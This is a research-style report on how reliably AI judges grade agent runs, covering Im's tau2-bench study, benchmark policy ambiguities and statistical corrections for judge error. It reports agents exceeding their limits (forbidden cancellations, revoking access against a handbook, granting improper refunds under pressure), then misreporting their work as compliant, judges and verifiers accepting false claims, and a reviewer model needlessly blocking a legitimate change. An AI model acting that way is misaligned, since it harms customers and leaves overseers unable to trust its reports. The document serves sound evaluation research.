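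The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure also leaves out the pairs that people called ties. If kappa includes those pairs, a judge loses agreement whenever it picks a winner in one of them. RewardBench doesn't have this complication, and chance explains nearly the whole gap there. Gemini's 95.6% agreement on RewardBench should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the researchers report 0.90.

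Sixteen of the judges also took repeat tests. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement score, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, but its first-answer share was 12.5 percentage points from an even split. A tester who reported only self-agreement would have ranked both among the best judges.

Length had almost no effect in this study. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges penalize padding, but they tested this by adding empty sentences to a fixed answer. MT-Bench answers differ in content as well as length, so the two results don't contradict each other. The MT-Bench study used a single prompt template, and its researchers warn against assuming the result holds for other rubrics.

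The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14, but the scores in the results support 15.) Part of the fall is due to how close the MT-Bench scores were. All 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference moves a judge several places. But Llama's kappa also fell, from 0.47 to 0.28. It predicted people's preferences about as well as much newer judges but was much worse at recognizing a correct answer. A good score on a preference benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell whether an agent obeyed a rule, especially since none of the three benchmarks contains agents' traces.

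### A reservation the agent should not have cancelled

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool and cancels the reservation. The conversation ends politely, and a judge reads it and passes the run.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports this case from a simulation on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The tool doesn't enforce the policy, so it does not stop the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a tool of this kind may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. No error appears in the trace, so the judge gets no warning from the tool's reply.

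Im collected 2,160 runs, from 90 tasks, two agent models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), four settings with different safeguards, and three repetitions of each. Four evaluators graded every run:

- **The benchmark's own scoring** compared the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer. It failed the cancellation.
- **A judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, received the conversation and the tool calls but no correct answer and no policy.
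- **The same judge with the policy document** received everything the first judge did plus the airline's or shop's full rules.
- **A write check**, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, used no model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred. It labeled the cancellation a "premature commitment", meaning a change the agent should not have made.

When the judge without the policy graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Im's counts give the following breakdown:

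| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring passes | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark scoring fails | 929 | 78 |

Kappa for this table is about 0.07, so the judge agreed with the benchmark barely more often than chance would predict. The judge passed 96% of all runs, including 92% of those that the benchmark failed. This high pass rate also makes the judge's self-agreement less impressive, since a judge that passed 96% of runs at random would agree with itself about 92% of the time.

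Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answers. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They chose runs that covered different patterns of disagreement, and Im then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the final human labels and, for comparison, how often a hypothetical evaluator that passes every run would match them.

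| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Database decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Write check | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Pass everything | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The judge was barely better than passing every run. On the task question, 40% of runs were false passes and 2% were false fails. This leniency has several possible causes, and Im's study does not distinguish between them. On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than passing every run.

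### The 11 forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a change that the task did not call for and that the annotators agreed was wrong. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document.

Missing evidence explains very little of this result. To limit costs, Im had cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of long conversations. When given the full text, the judge passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

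The benchmark's scoring and the write check each caught all 11 runs. The write check was certain to do so, because a run counted as one of the 11 only if it contained a change the task did not call for, and the check flags every such change. Its perfect score therefore doesn't measure how well it would find other errors. The check caught 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. A similar check on the refund agent would flag a payment that should not exist, but it would accept a payment of $900 in place of $90.

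Im then had two larger models from the same company grade the 120 runs with the full text.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 |

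GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, clearly outperformed the others without the policy document, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all of them but also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. A tester who looked only at the forbidden changes would have seen the improvement and missed those 40 runs.

Some of those 40 verdicts may reflect a different standard. The annotators had agreed to call a run compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge given the policy may have failed runs for such mistakes, though Im did not test this.

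A model can also be given too little evidence when it acts as a safeguard. In some of the settings, a second model reviewed each change before the agent could make it. Without safeguards, 11.1% of runs contained a forbidden change (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop), and the safeguards did not significantly reduce this. In one shop run, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool result, but the reviewer received only the first 800 characters. The safeguard ended the run with the customer's order unchanged, and the judge passed the run.

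The sample is small. Even if the 11 runs were fully independent, missing all 11 would be compatible with a judge that misses about 72% of such cases. The runs may not be independent, because Im ran each task many times and some of the 11 may come from the same task. The agents ran on models from April 2025, and all the judges came from OpenAI. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. The exact rates should not be applied to current agents or judges. The study does establish that these judges missed forbidden cancellations despite high self-agreement and access to the full trace and the policy document.

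### Task done, policy followed, action permitted

The evaluators in Im's study disagreed partly because they measured different things. Suppose the customer in the refund example is owed $240, and the policy requires a recorded reason for every refund and approval for any above $100.

| What the agent does | Task done | Policy followed | Each action permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $240 with approval but records no reason | Yes | No | Yes |
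| Pays $240 without approval | Yes | No | No |
| Makes three payments of $80 without approval | Yes | No, if the limit covers the total | Yes |
| Transfers the customer to a person, as the policy allows | No | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator that checks whether the customer received $240 will pass the first three runs. One that checks each payment against the limit will pass the third, even though the agent avoided the approval rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes runs like this, which pass every individual check but still break the policy. Approval thresholds and authority limits often depend on what happened earlier in a run, so checking one step at a time can't enforce them.

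The first kind of run, where the outcome is right but a required step is missing, appears to be common. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted the changes that agents made in otherwise successful tasks without first looking up information that the policy required. For a standard agent, these were 25.4% of changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks. The counts depend on a fixed set of checks derived from the policies, so different checks might give different rates. But if an agent cancels a reservation without looking up whether it qualifies, and the cancellation happens to be allowed, the agent was only lucky, and scoring by outcome can't distinguish its run from one in which the agent checked first.

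The agent's own report does not help much either. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that work under a long company handbook, GPT-5.5 received a plausible instruction to process an employee's departure. The handbook required it to hold and escalate the request. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 instead revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. Across the benchmark, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

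A single success rate can also hide the property a buyer cares about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 airline tasks in which simulated customers pressed the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on completing tasks reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

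AIUC-1's requirement D004, which covers tool calls, is mostly about whether actions are permitted. If a judge assesses whether the agent served the customer well, its pass rate would be poor evidence that the agent meets D004, even if its verdicts on service closely matched human ones.

### Rule-based scoring makes other errors

An earlier study found serious errors in both judges and fixed rules, although Im's results might suggest that fixed rules are simply better. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs of agents that used websites to shop, search and do office work. They then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the original benchmarks' scoring rules.

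When a judge passed a run, the experts agreed at most 70% of the time. The rules did better on this measure, at 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, and the rule failed it because the answer had to be the park's name alone.

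Errors like this can reverse a comparison between agents. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the experts judged that a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42% of tasks and a Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33%. Under the rules, the rates were 26% and 30%, which made the worse agent look better.

The judges often accepted an agent's account of what it had done. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another failed to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge passed it.

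Lù and colleagues also asked the judges two other questions about each run. When a GPT-4o-mini judge reported that an agent had repeated itself pointlessly, the experts agreed 79% of the time, but they agreed only 7% of the time when it reported that an agent had done something with possible side effects. The same judge was reading the same runs, so a tester who knew how well it recognized one property would have known little about how well it recognized the other.

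These judges are now old, and the kinds of error the study identified are more useful than its error rates. Together with Im's results, the study suggests that rules work well for comparing records, such as the state of a reservation, and badly for matching free text. Even the benchmark's scoring in Im's study wrongly failed 11% of runs and wrongly passed 7%, according to the annotators.

### What a judge could be valid against

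All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but Im's two annotators often disagreed. In the first round they agreed on the task in 84% of runs (kappa 0.69), on the database decision in 75% (0.48), and on policy compliance in only 65% (0.32).

The two annotators met, agreed on a clearer definition of compliance and relabeled all 120 runs for compliance. Their agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.31. Both called more runs compliant under the new definition, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%. The extra agreement was no more than would be expected from both becoming more lenient. They settled the remaining disagreements in a second meeting, so only the original labels show where they had disagreed.

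When human annotators agree poorly with each other, a judge's disagreement with them is hard to interpret. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tested whether models give up correct positions under pressure, compared labels from two people and a judge on the same 30 items. Kappa was 0.40 between the two people and 0.41 to 0.47 between the people and the judge. The judge agreed with the people as well as they agreed with each other, but it could still have been wrong on many items because the human labels were too uncertain to reveal its errors.

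More annotators would help somewhat. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five ratings per item are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and capturing the full range of opinion generally takes more than ten. A majority vote also gives a run that six of ten experts would fail the same label as one that all ten would fail, although a judge that passes the first makes a more excusable error.

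Extra annotators can't repair an unclear policy, though. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the policies in tau2-bench clause by clause and found 15 gaps or ambiguities in the airline policy. One clause prohibits changes to basic economy flights, while another lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin. The policy does not state whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. An agent could defend either allowing or refusing this, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

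Cao found that such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 32% of its attempts at those tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others, while the two other models' success rates were only about five points lower on the affected tasks. Cao thinks GPT-5 probably filled the gaps differently from the benchmark's writers. The affected tasks could instead be harder, but then one would expect the strongest model's success rate to fall least. The shop's policy had two gaps, but they caused no trouble because the shop's tools blocked the disputed actions.

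Even the cancellation rule can be read in two ways. The policy lists four conditions under which a flight can be cancelled, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. Another is travel insurance, which elsewhere in the policy entitles the customer to a refund. The list could therefore be read as limiting who may cancel, or only who gets money back. GPT-5 used the first reading in one attempt at a task and the second in another attempt at the same task.

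The next version of the benchmark, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. Its developers edited individual tasks but did not change the policy. As a result, the agent is now supposed to allow an upgrade followed by a flight change in one task and refuse it in another, so no judge could learn a single correct rule from those two labels.

Kirgis and colleagues also found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original tau-bench. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of the disagreement between Im's judge and the benchmark's scoring may therefore come from flaws in the benchmark, which is why the human labels were needed.

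Surface features of the text can also predict reference labels. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only these features, and they reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer was correct for about 60% of pairs. A judge can therefore score above chance on such labels without assessing the property they are supposed to record.

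Judges agree with humans much more when the criteria are specific. *iPrefBench* (2026) split the grading of 100 phone-agent runs into explicit criteria, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges that received notes on what each agent had to achieve reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. These results are good evidence that judges can apply clear criteria to agents' runs. They don't show that an agent that meets the criteria has the property its certificate names, which has to be established separately.

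For the refund policy, someone would have to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. Until then, a judge that passes the three payments of $80 is neither right nor wrong. Cao recommends examining a policy before collecting reference labels, accepting several answers where the text allows them, and reporting scores on the ambiguous cases separately.

### Whether one model can vouch for another

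There is also a general argument against relying on AI judges, whatever their scores. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that one model's approval can't justify another model's claim, because both are generated text and neither is an observation of the world. Their argument rests on three assumptions about how developers usually build agents:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and the output of its tools as the same kind of thing.
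2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is itself a language model.
3. It lets these outputs influence how much confidence it places in the agent's statements.

Suppose an agent proposes a refund and calls an "expert" tool, which is another language model. The tool returns a judgment that the refund is justified, and the system records this as evidence. Nobody has checked the payment database or the approval queue, so the system's confidence has increased without any new information about the refund. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that justification in such a system is bound to be circular, even with a better model, and they apply the same conclusion to AI judges.

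The conclusion holds only under those assumptions. Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into observers (such as database queries), computations (such as sorting), and generators (such as language models). A system that keeps these separate and never counts a generator's output as an observation avoids the circularity.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an agent that claimed a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. A second model, meant to verify the agent's actions, accepted the claim. The airline's database then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The verifier had based its opinion on the agent's claim, and only the database had information about the card.

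The argument is less convincing when the trace already contains the evidence, such as a database result that the agent misread. A judge that notices the mistake has drawn a correct conclusion that the agent missed, without observing anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar would not count this as justification, because they accept only rules of inference whose correctness someone has established independently and exclude a model's reasoning by definition. Taken strictly, this standard would also rule out most human reviewers, who read the same trace and write down an opinion.

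The disagreement is about whether a track record can justify trust. People rely on smoke alarms without knowing how they work, because somebody has tested them with smoke. If a judge has caught a known share of failures on similar runs with sound reference labels, its verdict on the next run is evidence. Kirgis and colleagues respond to a related worry, that every judge would need another judge to check it. They argue that looking for one specific behavior in a finished trace is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a useful grader.

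Im's results support both sides. The judge's approval was worthless for the 11 forbidden changes, which a simple comparison of records caught. But of all 53 wrong decisions about the database, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, while the write check caught only 24. The judge also wrongly failed 11 fully correct runs, compared with the check's two. Still, the judge must have offered something beyond the agent's own claims, because it found ten more errors than an independent check.

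A track record is less reassuring when the judge and the agent share an origin, as GPT-5's approval of its own faulty programs showed.

Errors in fixed checks may also have a shared origin. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced some benchmark errors to mistakes that affected both how developers generated the reference answers and how they later verified them. Im's write check has a similar weakness. It runs without a model, but it relies on a person's earlier decision about whether each task called for a change. If that person misread the policy, the check repeats the mistake.

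A judge may also fail to use observations it has access to. The tool-using judge that deferred to an expert's note had already checked all 200 customer records itself and found them correct.

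## Testing a judge and correcting scores for its errors

A judge can fail good runs or pass bad ones, so comparing its verdicts with experts' labels on a sample of runs should produce two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% fails 5% of good runs and passes 40% of bad ones.

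Specificity is usually harder to measure because a decent agent produces few bad runs. If the agent fails 5% of the time, experts who label 200 runs will find about ten failures. A judge that catches nine of the ten has a measured specificity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to 82–95%, but the experts would have to label about 2,000 runs to find 100 failures.

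Developers can also use a labeled sample to choose how to set up the judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports RAND's comparison of grading methods. Judges given a single rubric came 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale closer to the experts' scores than baseline judges did. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. That is a reason not to assume that the one-rule-at-a-time verdicts in Liao and colleagues' study were the correct ones, although RAND mostly graded essays and biology answers, which are quite unlike a list of 57 rules. The RAND team could not show that its result holds in general, and it advises developers to check a judge against experts in the relevant field before using it.

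### Making bad runs on purpose

Natural failures are scarce, but a tester can create some. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free RAND software that edits graded outputs and checks whether a judge responds as it should.

| Change to the input | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the output so that it breaks the rubric | Change the verdict |
| Add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | Keep the verdict |
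| Paraphrase the output | Keep the verdict |
| Lengthen or shorten it without changing the facts | Keep the verdict |
| Submit the same text again | Keep the verdict |

Editing an agent's trace takes more care, because changing one message can make it contradict a later one. The software uses one model to plan a series of edits and another to rewrite the chosen messages in order. A third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit the earlier ones. A person can then accept, correct or reject the result. The process can also turn a bad run into a good one.

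The RAND team tried this on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, using 16 traces edited to violate the rubric and 16 edited to satisfy it.

| Judge | Violations missed (of 16) | Good traces failed (of 16) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 81% |

Gemini and Opus have the same accuracy, but a certifier would probably prefer Gemini because it missed two violations while Opus missed five. A person can review a wrongly failed run, but nobody is likely to recheck a violation that the judge passed. But with only 16 traces of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

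Manufacturing failures also takes human work. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 violation traces by hand, mainly because the safety training of the model that made the edits interfered. A planted violation may also be easier or harder to spot than one an agent commits on its own, so specificity on planted failures is only a rough guide to specificity in use.

The team also ran the harness on three text benchmarks, with ten items from each, and concluded that layout changes generally disturb judges more than paraphrases do. The repeat test weakens that conclusion. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, judges gave the expected score to 35–53% of essays with altered layout, but to only 38% of unaltered essays. The evidence for a layout effect is better on responses to harmful requests, where 50–62% of verdicts were as expected after layout changes, compared with 68% on unchanged text.

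The result on FORTRESS, a benchmark on national-security misuse, is more worrying. When the software rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict, the four judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. Some of the rewrites may have been ambiguous, but a certifier would want to read them before using any of the judges.

### Separating leniency from favoritism

Error counts show how often a judge disagrees with experts, but they don't explain the disagreement. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical method for this from Britain's AI Security Institute. It treats each score as the result of several effects added together:

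tendency toward a high score = average + grader + agent + (grader × agent) + length

The grader effect measures whether the judge is generally more lenient than the experts, and the agent effect measures whether one agent does better than another. The combined term measures whether a particular grader favors a particular agent. For example, experts might pass 80% of each agent's runs, while a judge passes 80% of agent A's and 92% of agent B's. Without the combined term, the judge would look mildly lenient toward both agents. The combined term shows that the leniency applies only to B, and the length term can show whether B gains just because it writes longer messages.

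The method is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. A tester can decide in advance the smallest difference that matters, then check whether the whole range falls below it. The method can also put a margin of error on agreement statistics and distinguish random disagreement from a consistent pattern. As UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains, its main attraction is that one analysis can evaluate both the AI system and its grader.

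All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. They follow a fictional researcher who scores 100 answers, has a judge score them too, and discovers that the judge is stricter than she is. They illustrate what the method can detect but contain no evidence about any real judge. The estimates also depend on the human grades. If the experts and the judge both favor long answers, the model won't reveal a difference between them.

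### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once a tester knows a judge's two error rates, simple algebra can correct an agent's pass rate for them. Let p be the true pass rate, q the pass rate the judge records, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The recorded passes consist of good runs that the judge passes and bad runs that it should have failed:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

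q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose an agent truly passes 70% of its runs and the judge has Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.60. The judge passes 95% of the good runs (66.5% of all runs) and 40% of the bad ones (12% of all runs). The recorded pass rate is 78.5%, so the agent passes a 75% threshold that it should have failed. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 0.70.

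The correction also makes the estimate less precise. If the 78.5% comes from 200 runs, its margin of error is about 5.7 points either way. Dividing by 0.55 raises this to about 10 points. The error rates are also estimates, and if experts measured them on 100 good runs and 50 bad ones, the margin grows to about 14 points. The true pass rate could then be anywhere from 56% to 84%. That range includes the 75% bar, so the tester still can't say whether the agent met it.

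### Judges too weak to correct

The divisor in the formula, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs at the same rate. When J is close to 0, the correction is useless.

Im's simulated airline and shop runs are an extreme case. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, 39.9% of the judge's verdicts were false passes and 1.8% were false fails. Both figures are shares of all runs, so they can't go straight into the formula. An evaluator that passed everything would have been right on 56.8% of runs, which means that 56.8% were good and 43.2% were bad. The rates the formula needs are therefore:

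Se = 1 − 1.8 ÷ 56.8 ≈ 0.97

Sp = 1 − 39.9 ÷ 43.2 ≈ 0.08

The judge passed 92% of the bad runs, so its specificity was about 0.08. Mistaking 39.9% for the share of bad runs that passed would give a specificity of 0.60. J is about 0.045, so each one-point change in the recorded pass rate moves the corrected rate by about 22 points.

| Recorded pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 92.0% | −8% |
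| 93.9% | 34% |
| 94.9% (the actual figure) | 57% |
| 95.9% | 79% |
| 97.0% | 104% |

Even if all 2,160 runs were independent, chance alone could shift the recorded rate by about ±0.9 points, or roughly ±21 points after correction. Uncertainty in Se and Sp, which come from only 120 labeled runs, would add to this error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge Im tried, had 13.1% false passes and 13.2% false fails without the policy document. Its J was about 0.46, so a one-point change in the recorded rate would move the corrected rate by only 2.2 points.

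Im's weaker judge was not unusual. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a separate study on the same benchmark, tested whether judges could tell real successes from runs in which the agent had only claimed success. Given one run of each kind, the best judge would have identified the failure about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reusing error rates on another agent

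Measuring Se and Sp for every agent takes a lot of expert time. A single measurement can be reused across agents only if the judge's chance of error depends solely on whether a run is good or bad.

A small violation of this assumption can substantially distort the corrected score. Suppose that a new version of the 70% agent is no better than the old one, but its bad runs look more convincing, so the judge passes 50% of them instead of 40%. The recorded pass rate rises from 78.5% to 81.5%, a spurious gain of 3 points. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives 75.5%, a spurious gain of 5.5 points, because the correction divides the 3-point error by J.

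In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) demonstrated a much worse case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the difference that Fiedler estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
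|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The estimated lead already had the wrong sign, and correcting it with the same error rates for both models more than doubled its error. The true value was well outside the corrected estimate's interval. A second judge also reversed the lead, which was −22 points after correction.

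PPI++, the only method in the table to get the direction right, relies mainly on expert labels for the model under evaluation (the name stands for a refined form of prediction-powered inference). Experts label a random sample of its outputs, and the judge's verdicts on the rest adjust the result:

estimate = experts' pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

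If experts pass 70% of a sample, and the judge passes 80% of the sample but 78.5% of all runs, the sample was probably slightly easier than average. With λ = 0.7, the method subtracts 0.7 times that 1.5-point gap, which lowers the estimate from 70% to about 69%. The method chooses λ to suit the judge, giving a poor judge little weight. Fiedler's formula would give Im's weaker judge a λ of about 0.23, so a one-point change in that judge's pass rate would move the estimate by about a quarter of a point instead of 22 points.

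PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with caution when J is that low. Correcting with shared error rates can also mislead when the two models have similar values of J. On math questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but this correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judged score state whether it is corrected, report Se, Sp and J with their uncertainty, measure them separately for each model in a comparison, and make weaker claims when these values are poor.

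*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the same shortcut on agents, in a situation close to a certifier's quarterly retest. The study used 35 coding agents that had tried to fix 250 real software bugs. Test suites showed which fixes worked, and three judges graded the fixes without seeing the test results. How often a judge passed failed fixes depended heavily on the agent. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's.

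Judges were also more likely to pass failed fixes from better agents, even when Li compared agents on the same bugs (the average correlation was 0.82). Eight agents built on different software showed the same pattern. Li doesn't claim that greater ability causes it, but a judge that worked on a weak agent may still miss more of a strong one's failures. The test suites are imperfect too. A separate AI reviewer disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had passed, although these disputes were no more common for the better agents.

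Li then took 20 pairs of related agent versions and used each judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's score. Across the three judges, the corrected score was less accurate than the uncorrected one in 59 of 60 comparisons. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

A judge's verdict can depend on an agent's habits as much as on its ability. In the same study, judges graded customer-service conversations by two older agents. The final state of the shop's database showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded on 71% of retail attempts and GPT-4o on 62%, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 18 points ahead. The policy barred agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, as did 43% of GPT-4o's successful ones, but the database check did not test for it. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in almost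 a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The judge was arguably right to object, but error rates measured on GPT-4o would still have been no use for correcting Claude's score.

These results also limit what a tester can learn by having a judge regrade old traces. If the June judge gives March's traces the same verdicts as before, the judge probably hasn't changed. But it may still make different errors on June's agent, and the tester needs labels for June's runs to find them.

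Those labels provide most of the precision when comparing versions. Li simulated audits that labeled both versions' fixes for 80 randomly chosen bugs. The labels alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide for the difference between versions, and adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2 points. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judges' verdicts on those tasks added little information.

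### Rare failures

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 50 of 5,000 runs. The judge misses 90% of these actions and wrongly fails 2% of the good runs.

| | Judge fails the run | Judge passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action (50 runs) | 5 | 45 |
| Good run (4,950 runs) | 99 | 4,851 |

The judge's accuracy is 97%, less than the 99% it would get by passing every run. It raises 104 alarms, and only five are real. A person who reviewed all 104 would find those five and might conclude that the agent takes a forbidden action once in 1,000 runs, when the true rate is ten times higher.

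With Se = 0.98 and Sp = 0.10, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right pass rate: (0.9792 + 0.10 − 1) ÷ 0.08 = 0.99, or 50 failures. But the correction divides by J, which is only 0.08, so it magnifies chance variation in the number of false alarms. That number will vary by about ten from one batch of runs to the next. Ten more false alarms would raise the estimate from 50 failures to 175, and ten fewer would give a pass rate above 100%.

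Even a precise total would not show which of the 4,896 passed runs contain the 45 missed actions. The correction changes the pass rate but not any individual verdict. This may be enough for an insurer that needs an average failure rate, but it doesn't help the customer whose reservation the agent wrongly cancelled, or a developer who wants to find and fix the fault.

A better judge would help less than one might expect. If it caught 90% of the forbidden actions and still wrongly failed 2% of good runs, only 45 of its 144 alarms would be real. More than two-thirds of the reviewer's time would still go to runs with nothing wrong. For failures this rare, a fixed check on the payment or reservation records is usually better where possible.

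### Panels of judges

A panel of judges is meant to make the verdict on each run more accurate. If three judges are each right on 80% of runs and their errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right on 89.6% of runs.

Judges tend to stumble on the same runs, however. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that allows for this. It assumes that some runs are easier to grade than others, and that the differences between runs are larger when the judges' errors are more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 1, the judges are all right or all wrong on every run. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

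| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

The last two rows are close to what the researchers measured for panels made up of repeated calls to one model, where the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. The formula predicted the panels' accuracy to within two points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine.

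Yang and colleagues illustrate how little a larger panel helps with the smallest Qwen3 judge, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is an odd example because it was wrong more often than right, so five votes with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Correlation between errors prevented that drop, and it also limits how much extra votes can improve a good judge.

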